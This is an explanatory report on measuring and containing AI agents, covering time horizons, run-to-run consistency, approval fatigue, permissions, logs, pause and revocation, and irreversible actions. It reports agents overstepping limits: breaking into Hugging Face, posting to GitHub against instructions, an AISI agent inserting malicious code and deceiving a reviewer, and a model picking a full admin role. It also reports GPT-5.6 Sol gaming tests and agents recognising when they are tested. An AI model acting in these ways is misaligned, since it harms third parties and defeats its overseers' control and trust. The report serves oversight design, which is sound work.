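The most widely cited measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit research group. It is the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. To set each task's length, METR has people do the tasks, which are mostly programming, and takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to a review on emptysqua.re. The time horizon therefore measures human working time, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against reading it as the time an agent can run.

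On METR's original tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but at 80% success the figure was only 27 minutes. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. With $h$ at 289 minutes and $\beta$ at 0.585, the curve passes through both of METR's figures, and it can be extended to stricter requirements.

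| Success required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the final one reflects the shape of the curve more than anything about the model. At 99.9%, the reliability the operator requires of a van at a road closure, the curve gives a time horizon of about a tenth of a second. A time horizon can't show whether a model meets a requirement that strict. The operator would have to test one task directly, such as rebooking a missed delivery, and see no failures in about 3,000 independent runs.

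In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had also revised the task set since measuring Opus 4.5, so the two models' results are not strictly comparable. If Mythos Preview's success rate fell with task length as Opus 4.5's did, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half.

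### Eleven hours or 270

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on what counted as a failure. METR (2026) found that the model broke the rules of the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model sometimes exploited a fault in the test or used a method the task disallowed. METR normally scores such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

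| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the rule-breaking, because any run it missed would count as a success. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, but METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

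An operator deciding what work to give the agent should use the 11.3-hour figure, since a finished task is no use if the agent broke the rules to finish it. When deciding how tightly to contain the agent, the operator should consider the larger figures. An agent that fails under the rules can still do a great deal by breaking them, so a permission system designed around the 11.3-hour figure might be too weak.

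### Running the same task five times

A single success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs. One might have an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while the other always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Varies from run to run | Fails on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
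| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed in all of five runs | 33% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in three tries | 99% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that consistently fails on the same tasks is much easier to field than one that fails erratically, because the operator can find those tasks and exclude them. Retrying would make the erratic agent usable, but only if someone can tell a good result from a bad one and a failed attempt does no harm. Sending refunds doesn't meet the second condition.

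The measure in the last row comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For $T$ tasks, with a success rate of $\hat{p}_t$ on task $t$, it is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They turned off deliberate randomness in the models that had that option, so most of the remaining variation came from how the computers carried out the calculations.

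Consistency was low across the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the other tasks. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but on the web tasks it predicted which runs would fail no better than before. An operator who planned to send low-confidence work to a person would have missed many of the failures.

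The results cover two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each, and a model judged the rule violations. They don't give a failure rate for any real office. But they are enough to show that running each task once is not evidence of reliability, although most benchmarks still report scores from single runs.

### Who reads the approval requests

The obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for this approval by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people examine a plan more closely than one command in a long series.

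Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six of the 116 commands the automated check let through, so adding their review to the check would have provided almost no extra protection.

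Anthropic was testing its own product, and testers with nothing at stake may well be less careful than a developer protecting a company's database. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, but size is a poor measure of quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

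Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is partly right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical details and because the agent was slow. The interruptions show that people were present, but are weak evidence of whether they would catch a harmful action.

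The same study found that only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible, according to a model's classification. If the office agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its mix is similar, asking a person only about the irreversible ones would reduce the number of requests from 10,000 to 80, few enough to read. The operator should write the rule that decides which actions are irreversible conservatively, because it then becomes the weak point.

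### Permissions, logs and the stop command

If an agent lacks permission to take an action, nobody has to monitor it for that action. The operator can give the agent its own account, with no access to payment records, a £20 refund limit that the system enforces, and a login that expires each evening. These limits take work to maintain, because each new task may need a new permission, and people in a hurry tend to grant too much access. Agents can make the same mistake. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

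The log should record every action, the account used, the person who approved it and the value it replaced, so that someone can restore the old value. The log has to come from the tools rather than from the agent's description of its work, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

Pausing an agent is useful only if it happens quickly. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run ended only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of it a week later (Fortune, 2026). For an agent with access to anything valuable, the monitor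 should pause the run automatically and let a person decide whether to resume it.

Revoking access goes further, by cancelling the passwords and keys the agent uses. This prevents new actions using those credentials, but it does not recall data the agent has already copied, or stop programs it has started elsewhere, jobs it has scheduled, or other agents it has instructed. The operator therefore needs an inventory of all of these before it has to cut the agent off.

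### What nobody can undo

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Change tomorrow's rounds | Yes, until the vans leave | Keep the previous version |
| Move a booking | Only if the old slot is still free | Hold the old slot for an hour |
| Delete a customer's record | From a backup, losing later changes | Hide it for 30 days before deleting it |
| Pay a refund | Only if the customer returns it | Approval above £20 |
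| Email a customer | No | Hold outgoing messages for five minutes |
| Publish an address | No | Withhold the permission |

Several of the precautions make an irreversible action reversible for a while. They slow the agent somewhat, but they let a person catch a mistake after the agent has made it, which is much easier than predicting it.

Taking down a post does not undo its publication. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to an internal chat. It instead posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, as the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on told participants to do. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This disclosure of a better way to train a small language model hurt no one, but closing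 the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customers' addresses.

Stopping an agent midway can also do damage. Suppose the office agent is moving 10,000 bookings to a new system and deletes each batch from the old one before saving it in the new one. If someone stops it between the two steps, that batch is lost. If it is stopped after sending a new map of road closures to 400 of 1,000 vans, the other 600 will keep using the old map. And if the operator has revoked its access, the agent can't finish the job or reverse it.

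Software engineers have good remedies for much of this. They can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, and have the agent copy and check the data before it deletes anything. Longer jobs need checkpoints, where every record is consistent and the agent can safely wait. These are the agent's equivalent of a minimal risk condition. A pause command should normally let the agent reach the next checkpoint, while revocation should take effect at once because it is meant for cases in which any further action might do harm.

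### The 122 runs and the long-running model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a containment failure in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

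| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers do not measure failure rates in ordinary use. The public cannot get the models in that configuration, nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. Still, AISI notes that some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The ten runs were also connected, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs are weak reassurance about the other models, because even if the runs were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 15.

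AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitor for the exercise itself. It has since begun adding one, along with tighter limits on internet access, which it now treats as needing justification each time. It also concedes that in several cases only an alert human prevented a worse outcome.

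OpenAI's July account describes how the company paused a model and later returned it to use. The model was built for very long tasks, and OpenAI had been using it internally, under monitoring, when it began acting outside its limits in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. After pausing it, engineers turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions, because the steps can each look acceptable while together producing a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it.

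Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One of these was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on a shared machine if it had not timed out. The severity of that failure depends on what else was running. OpenAI reported no serious breach in the several weeks after it restored access, but it did not say how many replays it ran or how much the model was used. OpenAI also designed the test, judged the results and decided whether to restore access, much as Waymo did in June.

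### What carries over from vehicles

Most of the method for the vans also works for the office agent. The operator still has to define failure before testing, count failures per task or action instead of per mile, and distrust a long record of similar tests. A backup that shares the agent's weaknesses is still a poor one, which is a reason to have the refund system enforce the £20 ceiling instead of using another model to detect large refunds.

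Repeated testing is much faster for a software agent than for the vans. With a hundred copies of the agent working on a dummy booking system, 3,000 ten-minute tasks take five hours, whereas the vans would need months to encounter 3,000 real road closures. A new version of the model can go through the whole set overnight, so there is little excuse for relying on the old version's record.

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and OpenAI's safety document reports more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Labelling a test track doesn't change how a van behaves on it, but an agent may behave better when it detects a test. If it does, even 3,000 clean runs could all overstate its reliability, so the operator also needs evidence from monitored real work.

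Limits on an agent also need a different kind of testing, because a persistent agent may try one route after another until something works. A van barred from dual carriageways may stray onto one by mistake, but it does not search for a way around the ban. The chance that a barrier holds against an agent depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, an agent making 1,000 independent attempts would get through at least once 63% of the time. The operator should therefore treat an agent's first blocked attempt to exceed its authority as a reason to pause the run, even though the barrier worked.
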